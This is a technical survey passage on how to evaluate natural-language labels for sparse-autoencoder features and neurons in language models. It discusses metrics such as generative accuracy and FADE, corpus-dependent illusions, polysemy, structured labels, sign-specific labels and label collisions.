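Most tests of agreement count a feature as either active or inactive on a passage, so they don't show whether a label fits the strongest activations, the weakest or both. Under the criteria adapted from normality and continuity, a text written from the label alone should activate the feature about as strongly as the strongest natural examples do. The label should also fit moderate and weak activations, though less closely as the activations get weaker.

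### Writing texts from the label

*SAEExplainer* uses a version of the prototype test called generative accuracy. A language model that sees only the label writes ten sentences intended to activate the feature. The score is the share of them that take it above half of its recorded maximum $M_f$:

$$\text{generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\big[a_f(x_k) > 0.5\,M_f\big] .$$

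Existing labels score poorly on it. Across six layers from three models, with 300 features per layer, Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 16% and 38%. Labels from stronger explainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, scored between 19% and 56%. Even the paper's own explainer, trained on this kind of feedback, scored between 27% and 58%.

The mislabelled features for Dart and for "Hates" in film titles show how much a feature's activation can differ between texts that fit different labels. The Dart feature had an activation of 0 on a sentence about wrapping a button in an HTML template, which was written from the old "web development" label. It reached 135.5 on a sentence written from the paper's replacement label, which names Dart and several of its libraries. The "Hates" feature had an activation of 0 on a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends", which was written from GPT-5's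 label about third-person singular verbs. It reached 12.4 on a list of invented film titles that each contained "Hates".

Both successful sentences activated their features well above the maximums recorded on Neuronpedia, which were 80.6 for the Dart feature and 3.0 for "Hates". If the new values replace $M_f$, the membership of the best corpus example falls from 1 to 0.59 for Dart and to 0.24 for "Hates". The pass mark for "Hates", half the old maximum, was therefore only 12% of the activation its new sentence reached. A tester should report the raw activations as well as the pass rate, because matching the best natural example can be a low standard.

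### The four FADE scores

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine a test on generated texts with three others. They make four assumptions, which they call necessary simplifications:

- A text either expresses a concept or doesn't.
- Any given concept is rare in ordinary text.
- A feature activates much more strongly on texts that express its concept. (The concept may have unrelated parts, provided the label names them all.)
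- Changing the feature's activation changes the model's output in a predictable way.

The natural texts are 5.4 million sentences from the Pile, a public text collection, and GPT-4o mini writes and rates the test texts. The features come from single layers of Gemma-2-2b, its SAEs and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampled 1,000 at a time.

**Clarity** measures whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary text does. GPT-4o mini writes texts in response to 15 requests, and the whole natural dataset serves as the comparison. If $A_c$ holds the activations on the generated texts and $A_n$ those on the comparison texts, the score is

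$$G = \left|\,2\cdot\frac{\sum_{a_c\in A_c}\sum_{a_n\in A_n}\mathbf{1}[a_c>a_n]}{|A_c|\,|A_n|}-1\,\right| .$$

The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen generated text activates the feature more than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 1 means complete separation and 0 means none. The formula omits ties, which have to count as half. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so without this correction, a label whose texts never activate the feature would have a fraction of 0 and a score of $|0-1| = 1$.

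Clarity is less strict than generative accuracy because it depends only on the order of the activations. Suppose an SAE feature is active on one ordinary sentence in 1,000, and every generated text reaches a tenth of its maximum. Each generated text then activates the feature more than at least 99.9% of ordinary sentences do, so clarity is at least 0.998, even though none of the texts is a prototype. Clarity also takes an absolute value, so a label for whatever makes a neuron strongly negative gets a full score too, which makes it harder to keep separate labels for the two signs.

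**Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural texts. Puri and colleagues draw 500 sentences for each feature, 50 from its strongest activations and 450 spread over the lower ranges. GPT-4o mini rates each sentence 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. Puri and colleagues discard the sentences rated 1 and compare the feature's activations on those rated 2 with its activations on those rated 0.

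**Purity** uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations belong only to the labelled concept. It is the average precision

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of texts above activation threshold $j$ that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of concept texts above that threshold. Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of the concept, so their $p_j$ is what the section on agreement calls recall.

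**Faithfulness** here means something narrower than a faithful label. It measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept. Puri and colleagues multiply the activation by factors from −50 to 50, let the model continue 50 texts for 30 tokens each, and record the share of continuations that express the concept. If $R$ lists these shares and $R_0$ is the share when the feature is at zero,

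$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(R)-R_0,\ 0)}{1-R_0} .$$

If 10% of continuations express the concept at a factor of zero and 40% do at the best factor, the score is $0.3/0.9 = 0.33$. This test is run only when clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5. The section on effects covers what such interventions can establish.

### Four diagnosed features

Taken together, the scores can reveal what is wrong with a label, as three invented cases illustrate. Each case has 500 rated sentences, and the top 50 activate the feature strongly.

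| Sentences that match the label | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| The top 50 and no others | 1 | 1 |
| Every second sentence in the top 50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The top 50 and every ninth of the rest | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Puri and colleagues' feature 128 responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". It resembles the first row, with high responsiveness and purity. A random sample of a few hundred sentences will rarely mention a leather belt, so almost every sentence about belts in the sample uses the idiom. The error shows up as low clarity, because a language model asked to write about "belt" will mostly write about clothing. If only three of 15 generated texts use the idiom and the other 12 leave the feature at zero, clarity is about 0.2.

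Feature 7657 fits the second row. Its label captures the main concept, but purity is low because the feature also responds strongly to other things. The label for feature 10647 is too broad, and both responsiveness and purity are low, as in the third row. "Belt" is also too broad, so the scores probably differ because the label for 10647 covers things that are common in ordinary text. Feature 1776 responds strongly to "each" but also to many general, unrelated words, which lowers purity. It also lowers clarity, presumably because ordinary sentences full of those words often activate the feature as much as the generated ones do.

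The pattern for "belt" seems common among SAE features. Puri and colleagues found a cluster with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Neuronpedia's labels had an average clarity of 0.43 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.29 for one with 65,000, while responsiveness hardly changed (0.67 and 0.64). Their hypothesis, which fits the examples, is that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate label that would have activated a feature in the smaller SAE misses the corresponding one in the larger.

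### High simulation scores with low purity

Puri and colleagues also examined labels that the research group Transluce had written for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons. Transluce had trained its explainer on labels with high simulation scores. Many of the explainer's labels also had high simulation scores but low purity. In the top 10% by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness were only marginally better than in the whole sample, and purity was worse.

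Feature 5183 had a simulation score of 0.77. Its label described names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna", which do activate the feature, so the label scored well on clarity and responsiveness. But its purity was close to zero, because the feature also responds to the word "is" in some contexts and to certain patterns in code. Puri and colleagues' own label, about the word "is", had much higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness. They prefer it as the more accurate description, though it leaves out the names and the code. Each label correctly describes something that activates the feature, but would mislead anyone who took it as complete.

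### Why generated texts favour narrow labels

The prototype test can even score a narrow label above a better one, because texts written from a label can't show what the label leaves out. All ten sentences written from "armies retreating" might strongly activate the feature for going back, while two of the ten written from "going back" might use a phrase the feature doesn't respond to. The narrow label would then score 100% and the better one 80%.

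An explainer trained on such a test can learn to exploit this. To create training data, *SAEExplainer* samples six candidate labels for a feature, has a language model write four texts from each, and chooses the label whose texts reach the highest activation. As the number of candidates rose from two to six to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the score for describing the feature's effects fell. The paper suggests that choosing labels by activation narrows their meaning. The replacement label for the Dart feature lists so many libraries and keywords that a high activation can't show which matter.

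Labels written from generated texts have a similar bias. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to take a direction inside another model and write text that activates it. The trained model is good at finding prototypes. For 512 SAE features in Qwen3.6-27B, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature 89% of the time, and 31% of the time it activated the feature more strongly than any passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

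De Schamphelaere and colleagues then gave an explainer the 16 strongest of 64 generated texts for each feature. A scorer used the resulting labels to classify unseen corpus passages, including activating passages drawn from four bands of activation strength. It accepted only 38% of the activating passages, compared with 71% when the explainer had worked from corpus text. It also rejected more of the non-activating passages, so the labels were specific but too narrow. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated texts, since their training rewards only the best text for a direction. But selecting more varied texts from the 64 did not close the gap. Perhaps the 64 never included the kinds of passage that activate a feature moderately.

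### One neuron, three convincing labels

Top examples from a single corpus can suggest a misleading label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of particular songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Those from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. An explainer shown only one of these corpora would have produced a label that seemed sensible but did not fit the other two.

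Annotators found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's vector space, so a clear pattern was not evidence that the neuron had a meaning of its own. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ from one corpus to the next. Sentences close together in that space tend to be alike, so the top ten sentences have something in common even if the direction means nothing. And annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

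One of their tests was an early version of the graded-fit criterion. They divided each corpus into fifths by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions track something across their whole range, but most of the trends were specific to one kind of text.

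BERT is far behind current models, and the figure of 2.5 patterns can't be applied to SAE features. But labels still depend on the corpus. Puri and colleagues removed line breaks in preprocessing, so for a feature that responds to new lines, their explainer received only unrelated sentences and produced the label "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares labels over four corpora, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended, but still bases each label on the ten sentences that activate the feature most.

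### Moderate and weak activations

To test graded fit, one can divide a feature's activations into bands and record how often the label fits in each. An overall figure can hide large differences between bands. Suppose a label fits 95% of the passages in the strongest tenth and 20% of the rest. Counting every activating passage equally, recall is $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.20 = 0.275$. If membership averages 0.8 in the strongest tenth and 0.1 elsewhere, weighting each passage by its membership gives a graded recall of 0.55. If an explainer is given only the strongest examples, recall estimated from those examples would be 0.95.

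Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored significantly better on detection and fuzzing when they gave the explainer examples from the whole distribution of activations, or from each of several bands, rather than top examples alone.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested, without using labels, whether weaker activations have anything in common for a label to describe. The test used SAEs for the small model SmolLM2 135M. Judges saw five passages, four that activated a feature to a similar degree and one that didn't activate it at all, and had to pick the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Human judges averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. Language models did up to 20% better on the strongest tenth of activations than on the weakest tenth, where they still scored well above chance. For the most interpretable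 features, accuracy was above 75% at every activation level.

In a second version, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of its range. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time when four passages were from the strongest tenth and one was from the weakest. With four weak passages and one strong one, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Both results should be near 20% if most features only detected whether a concept was present, and well above 20% if activation measured the degree of a single quality. Paulo and Belrose see no clear evidence of such graded features. A plausible explanation is that strong passages share an obvious pattern, which makes a weak one stand out, while weak passages have too little in common for a strong one to look odd.

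A label may not fit best at a neuron's highest activations. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that different concepts occupy different ranges of one neuron's activation. In a Llama model given news stories, neuron 1525 has typical activations on stories about computer chips and activations at the upper end on stories that mix technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi. These examples are weak evidence, since the label "technology" would cover most of them. Stronger evidence is that suppressing a concept only within its own range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron. A faithful label for such a neuron would have to state the activation range it describes.

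Testing graded fit also depends on judgements that have been difficult for language models. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, but on only 45% of those it rated as partly expressing it. FADE discards the partial cases, which is sensible for a yes-or-no test, but a graded test needs them. Newer models may well rate them better.

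### Are weak activations noise?

A label should arguably ignore weak activations. An SAE must rebuild every vector from a limited dictionary, so it may activate a feature weakly when no better one is available. A label broad enough to cover those cases would be vague. Strong activations also have larger effects on the model's predictions.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a feature that activates when the model should repeat the word "board" from earlier in the text. Its strong activations were highly specific to that situation, but many of the weaker ones appeared to be false positives. Some of these were looser instances of the same pattern that the simple automatic check had missed. The paper attributes others to the size of the dictionary, about 16,000 features. Most of the feature's total activation still came from genuine cases.

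This is a good argument for giving weak activations less weight, but not for leaving them out of the test, because judges can use the intruder task to check whether they are noise. If judges can't tell weakly activating passages from inactive ones, leaving them out of the label loses little. If the weak passages clearly share a different theme, the label is incomplete. If they are looser examples of the labelled concept, as with some of the "board" cases, the label was right and the scorer was too strict. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that weak activations are often not pure noise, at least in the small model they studied.

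Weak activations also matter more for some uses of a label than for others. An auditor whose tool reports only activations above half the maximum can rely on a label tested only in that range. That testing isn't enough if a classifier adds up the feature's activations over a document, because 40 tokens at 0.1 add as much to the total as five at 0.8.

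## One concept or several, and how long a label may be

Some features respond strongly to one theme and weakly to another, and there may be no short phrase that covers both. The criterion adapted from convexity requires all the inputs that activate a feature to be of the one kind named by the label. The criterion adapted from description length requires each part of the label to improve it enough to justify the added length. The two criteria conflict when a feature responds to several things, because an accurate label for it has to be a list.

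### What a second concept costs

Suppose 60% of the passages that activate a feature are about concept A and 40% are about an unrelated concept B, and the feature is active on every passage about either.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An umbrella term that fits ten times too many passages | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |

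The label "A" is easy to believe because the feature is active on every passage about A. On a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the label correctly classifies all the inactive passages and 60% of the active ones, for an accuracy of 80%. A reader could easily attribute the other 20% to noise.

Whether the explainer detects B depends on which examples it is given. If B makes up 5% of the activating passages, a random sample of 40 will contain no examples of B 13% of the time, and if B makes up 1%, 67% of the time. If the explainer is given only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and A activates it more strongly than B does, B can be missing however common it is.

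Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rule, under which extra words must improve prediction by more than they add in complexity, gives a way to decide whether "or B" should stay. Take 100 active and 100 inactive passages. Someone who knows only the label "A" can be sure of the 60 passages about A, but has to treat the other 140 alike, although 40 of them are active. The cost of that uncertainty is

$$40\log_2\frac{140}{40} + 100\log_2\frac{140}{100} \approx 121 \text{ bits}.$$

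If the extra words take 20 bits, they are well worth adding. If B accounts for only one of the 100 active passages, the words save only 8 bits and should be cut. With ten times as many passages in the same proportions, they save 81 bits and should be kept. Given enough data, any genuine second concept saves more bits than its words take, however rare it is. The rule therefore identifies padding but sets no upper limit on length.

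### The dispute over lists

In the FADE framework, Puri and colleagues allow a concept to have unrelated parts as long as the label names them all. *SAEVerbalizer*, by Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), is stricter. They trained a language model to write a label from a feature's dictionary direction, without any text that activates the feature. Their training labels came from Neuronpedia, and a second language model filtered out the bad ones.

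The filter's final stage gives each feature three scores based on up to eight strongly activating examples. The first rates how consistent the examples are with each other, the second rates whether the label gives a single specific account of them, both from 1 to 5, and the third is the share of examples that fit the label. The instructions allow a comma-separated label only if its terms describe "one unified local property". A list of different meanings must score low even if every example matches something on it. To enter the training set, a label needs at least 4 on both ratings and, with eight examples, at least seven matches, so a label of the form "A or B" could match all eight and still be excluded.

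The best argument for accepting lists is that a labeller can't change the feature. If a feature responds to both cats and cars, "cats or cars" is true of it, and an auditor who gets only "cats" will misread every activation on a car. The argument against lists is that they are too easy to write. An explainer can write one item for each of ten unrelated passages, producing a label that matches all ten but predicts nothing about an eleventh. Even an accurate list gives a reader little to extrapolate from. Someone who learns that a feature activates on "retreat", "circle back" and "regression" can guess that it will also activate on "return", but "cats or cars" gives no basis for guessing a third case. Convexity protected this kind of inference on a numerical scale.

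Judging the quality of the label separately from the unity of the feature resolves much of the disagreement. The filter's consistency rating doesn't depend on the label, so it can be used to test whether the feature has one concept. A label that lists all of a feature's concepts can then pass on agreement while the feature fails on unity, and a user can see both results. Excluding such a feature makes sense when choosing training data, but less so in an audit, because the feature will keep activating whether or not it has a label.

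A labeller has to check whether a list such as "A or B" is complete by testing it on unseen passages. If the list covers nearly all of them, the feature probably represents two concepts. If each new batch contains something that isn't on the list, the list only records the examples the labeller has already seen, and it would be better to give no label.

Features of the second kind may be common. Before building the filter, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen features from a 262,000-feature SAE for Gemma 3 27B. They found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the strongest examples for 155 of them. Of the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The sample covers one layer of one model, and a person looking for what the highlighted tokens have in common can miss a pattern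 that lies elsewhere. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* with some activations that were judged unrelated by a tool that used only the preceding text. Those activations often came just before the word "boat".

An explainer can also merge two concepts into a label that looks like one. When Meng and colleagues fed their model two directions at once, one labelled "love and enthusiasm" and the other "coffee and its contexts", it produced "love of coffee". Similarly, "river names and descriptions" and "overflowing" became "river overflow". These results are evidence, as they argue, that the model combines meanings sensibly. But if a single feature's direction mixed love and coffee, the model could also produce "love of coffee" for a feature that activates on either, and that label would be far too narrow. The examples combine separate features, so how often this happens within one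 feature is unknown.

Writing several labels for a feature avoids this danger. *SAGE* keeps several candidate explanations, has a language model write texts to test each one, and revises them according to the activations. Prediction accuracy stopped improving at ten starting explanations, although adding more kept increasing the computation required. These are initial guesses, so the figure does not mean that features have ten concepts. Separate labels also show which part is inaccurate. Suppose "A" matches 60 passages, all active, while a loose phrase for B matches 40 active passages and 160 inactive ones. The combined label has a precision of 0.38, while the separate labels have precisions of 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B.

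### Word forms and meanings

A feature active on "bank" in both "bank loan" and "river bank" represents two concepts if only meanings count as concepts. If word forms count too, the feature represents one concept, and "the word 'bank' in any sense" is a short and accurate label.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared neuron activations on pairs of sentences to find out how much apparent mixing of concepts comes from shared words. They used 407 words with clearly different senses, a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word, and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The target words in each pair shared their form, their meaning, both or neither. In every model, activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. For Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117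 and 0.076, respectively.

They express the difference as a share of the full range of similarity:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{same word}} - S_{\text{same meaning}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}} .$$

A ratio above 0 means that form contributes more than meaning to the overlap, and a ratio of 1 means that form accounts for all of it. The ratio was 0.45 for Llama 2 70B and fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do not just inherit this effect from the input token vectors. That is doubtful, because their own check requires the neurons' ratio to exceed that of the input vectors, which was between 0.71 and 0.88, and most of the neurons' ratios above are lower. It seems more likely that word identity comes from the input vectors and fades as the model computes the word's meaning.

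SAEs do not remove the effect. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the features active on these ambiguous words had similar activations for both senses. For GPT-2, an SAE with 128,000 features gave almost the same proportions as one with 32,000.

The paper's main example is feature 5132 in the smaller GPT-2 SAE. Neuronpedia labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it activates about equally on both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. The label is clearly much too narrow. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form, which is less convincing because "foot" and "church" don't share a form or a meaning. A feature that is active on nearly half of all inputs will usually be active on both senses of a word. It may track something very general, and a list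 of the 232 words would also be a poor label for it.

The word "too", which can mean "excessively" or "also", is a cleaner case. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, found one feature for both senses in an SAE for GPT-2 large. Another SAE, trained with a penalty on features that are easy to build from shared components, had a separate feature for each. Levinson scored the labels with a version of fuzzing in which a judge must tell a genuine example from one with its most active tokens replaced, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mixed feature scored 0.727, while the separate features scored 0.681 for "excessively" and 0.174 for "also". A feature that mixes senses can therefore score higher than the features that separate them, probably because prediction is easy when the label names a word.

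A label such as "bank" is faithful if it explicitly names the word, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean financial institutions. Word forms explain only part of the mixing in neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word forms, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer lost the flag, and the average across layers was 10.4%. They call this a conservative estimate.

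### Weighting features by their share of activation

A feature like 5132 appears in almost every text an auditor examines, but it counts as only one of 32,000 when researchers report what share of a dictionary's features is interpretable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, think this way of counting is a mistake. They want a dictionary to consist of "atomic interpretable units", ideally with features and concepts matched one to one. They derive five requirements from this aim: no two features for the same concept, no missing concepts, no feature with several concepts, no feature that never activates, and few features active on any one input.

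They weight features by dominance, the fraction of total activation that a feature supplies on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|} .$$

Across SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. If every feature contributed equally, ten would supply 0.25% in the smallest of these SAEs. If those ten were the only features that represented more than one concept in an SAE with 10,000 features, 99.9% of its features would represent a single concept, but the other ten would still supply 7.8% of the activation on a typical input.

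Real dictionaries seem to err in this direction. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and report that the most dominant features are systematically less interpretable and more often redundant. Making an SAE sparser may not help, since sparser SAEs tended to concentrate more activation in a few features. For GPT-2 Small, this held in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and architecture.

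A label's success at predicting a feature's activation on unseen text is evidence that the feature has a single concept only if the label itself names a single concept. The label "A or B" can perfectly predict the activations of a two-concept feature, so a tester needs to check the label's wording as well as its prediction score.

### Labels in a structured language

Labels in ordinary prose are often long without being more informative. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for the number 54, whose label described "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". The paper replaces prose with a small formal language modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text.

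| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |
| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | A time followed by "p.m." |

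A vertical bar between two parts means "or", and a question mark makes a part optional. The label for 54 becomes `[:symbol 54:]`. The language has separate notation for form (`[:symbol bank:]`) and meaning (`[:field financial institutions:]`), so the explainer has to choose between them.

Boggust and colleagues compared these structured labels with two kinds of prose label on SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 features per layer. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored all the labels. The median structured label had 41 characters, against 139 and 55 for the two prose methods. The structured labels beat the method with shorter prose on several measures. Across both prose methods, Boggust and colleagues could rule out a loss of more than 5% on clarity for every SAE, but on detection and responsiveness for only one SAE each. Their main result, that the two formats are equally accurate,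 is therefore better supported for texts written from the label than for recognising activating passages.

The structured labels were also more repeatable. When the explainer received different samples of the same feature's examples, its structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the shorter prose labels and never for the longer ones.

Twenty-four AI experts then used the labels to write, for each of 12 features, three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. On nine of the features, participants did at least as well with structured labels as with the longer prose ones. Readers may treat unnecessary words in a label as conditions. For example, one feature was active on "expected to", but its prose label added that the phrase indicates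 anticipation. One participant therefore wrote a near miss about the meaning of the phrase "expected to", and it activated the feature strongly.

Shorter labels weren't always better. When given the label `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose label mentioned specific events, so participants wrote longer phrases that activated it strongly. Boggust and colleagues also acknowledge that `[:field musician:]` wrongly suggests "guitarist" for a feature that responds to names such as Taylor Swift. The formal notation defines how the parts of a label combine, but readers still have to interpret each category.

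For a feature with two concepts, the language gives labels such as `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. Software can count the alternatives, delete them one at a time and score what remains, so the brevity test is almost mechanical. The language can't help with badly mixed features, for which the explainer produced long strings of unrelated words and punctuation marks. The user study didn't test such cases because it used only features with accurate labels of both kinds.

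No single length limit will suit every layer. In a sample of 1,000 features per layer, labels for later layers needed more parts, and more abstract ones. A limit that suits features for single words would force the explainer to leave necessary conditions out of labels for other features.

### Positive and negative activations

Some neurons that seem to mix concepts may simply keep one for each sign. In many current language models, a neuron computes two numbers from a token's vector, $g$ and $u$, and combines them:

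$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}} .$$

The first number acts as a gate. If $g$ is 2, it contributes a factor of 1.76, so the activation is 5.3 when $u$ is 3 and −5.3 when $u$ is −3. These two cases push later layers in opposite directions, and the texts that cause them may have nothing in common.

Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. By comparison, his project at OpenAI in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard have changed since, and Cammarata says the new figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing.

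He argues that much of the remaining variety comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related patterns as well during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself". This history makes the combination much less arbitrary than it looks. But a faithful label still has to list the patterns or describe how they are connected, because no ordinary phrase covers both "iy" and "do it yourself" without covering much else.

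Tigges and colleagues reach a similar view by tracing how neurons interact with the rest of the network. They group a neuron's activations into modes according to the computation it takes part in, and find that most neurons have one mode or one that matters far more than the others, though they accept that some are polysemantic. Their labels predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron is active on a passage, but the test compares these passages with random text, which rarely reveals that a label is too broad. Having a single mode also does not mean that a neuron represents a single concept, because the grouping prioritizes computation over the meaning of the text.

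Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding about outputs can't settle how to write a label for activations. Their "John" neuron, for example, outputs a single word, but a description of its inputs needs two entries, one for the password tool and one for the Gospel. The neuron also produces that word only through negative activations, so a labeller who looked only at positive ones would miss it.

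Other researchers are less convinced that networks are so tidy. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Someone explaining a large model's output may therefore have to read far more labels, even if each one is short and correct. This result is not evidence that individual neurons mix concepts.

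The evidence for separating the signs is good enough to change how researchers label neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, at least 80% of neurons have one at each pole, but the two jobs may be unrelated. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on the 10% of tokens that express C, −8 on another 10% that express D, and 0 elsewhere. Simulation scoring, which correlates predicted with actual activations, then gives these results:

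| Label | Correlation |
|---|---|
| C | 0.75 |
| C or D, without signs | 0 |
| C when positive, D when negative | 1 |

The unsigned list names everything that activates the neuron, yet it scores zero because the scorer predicts a high positive activation for D. The incomplete label scores much higher. A scorer that rates tokens from 0 to 10 can't predict a negative activation, so each pole needs its own test as well as its own label.

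A reader can't work out the negative label by reversing the meaning of the positive one. When Meng and colleagues reversed the SAE direction for "lessons learned", their model's label became "lesson plan", and "more information" became "how to do something". Most SAE features never activate below zero, so their activations don't need a negative label. For a gated neuron, if the explainer received only examples with positive activations, it is safest to read a label without a sign as a claim about positive activations only. If the explainer received the largest activations regardless of sign, even that reading is unsafe.

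## Distinguishability: does the label separate its feature from the others?

The label "plural nouns" may be entirely true of a feature, but if a hundred other features also activate on plural nouns, a reader can't tell which of them it belongs to. An index number would identify the feature uniquely but wouldn't tell the reader when it activates. In the learned rule bases of the 1990s, fuzzy sets lay so close together that no two ordinary words could distinguish them. Feature labels can fail to distinguish even clearly different features, because labellers reuse the same few phrases.

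### One label for 101 features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this problem descriptive collision and measures it in labels written by people. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had produced the labels for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which traces how small groups of SAE features produce particular behaviours in a model. If $E(f)$ is the label of feature $f$, the feature's collision cluster is the set of all features with exactly the same label:

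$$C(f) = \{\, g : E(g) = E(f) \,\} .$$

The 722 features, from the models Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, have only 235 distinct labels. Of these features, 82.1% share their label with at least one other, and 40.3% share it with at least nine others. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 features.

McCann reports a mean cluster size of 3.07, which is 722 divided by 235, or the average number of features per label. It's easy to misread this as the size of the cluster that a typical feature belongs to. Most labels cover one feature, but most features are in the larger clusters. If $n_a$ features have label $a$ and there are $N$ features in all, a randomly chosen feature belongs to a cluster of average size

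$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2 .$$

McCann lists the sizes of the fifteen largest clusters, which contribute 20.2 to this average. The remaining labels bring it to about 22, so a feature shares its label with about 21 others on average, rather than two.

McCann also expresses the problem in bits. The descriptive resolution of a set of labels is the amount of information a label gives about which feature it belongs to:

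$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a .$$

The first term is the information needed to pick one feature out of $N$, which is 9.50 bits for 722 features. The second is the information a reader still lacks after reading the label, here 2.85 bits. The labels therefore supply 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed. The missing 2.85 bits equal a choice among $2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$ equally likely features. This is well below 22 because the logarithm reduces the influence of the largest clusters.

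These figures probably overstate how often labels collide in a whole dictionary. Marks and colleagues studied, among other things, how a model chooses between "is" and "are", so they would have found many features for grammatical number. But the figures also miss some collisions, because only labels with identical wording count. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) are in separate clusters, although few readers could say how the features differ.

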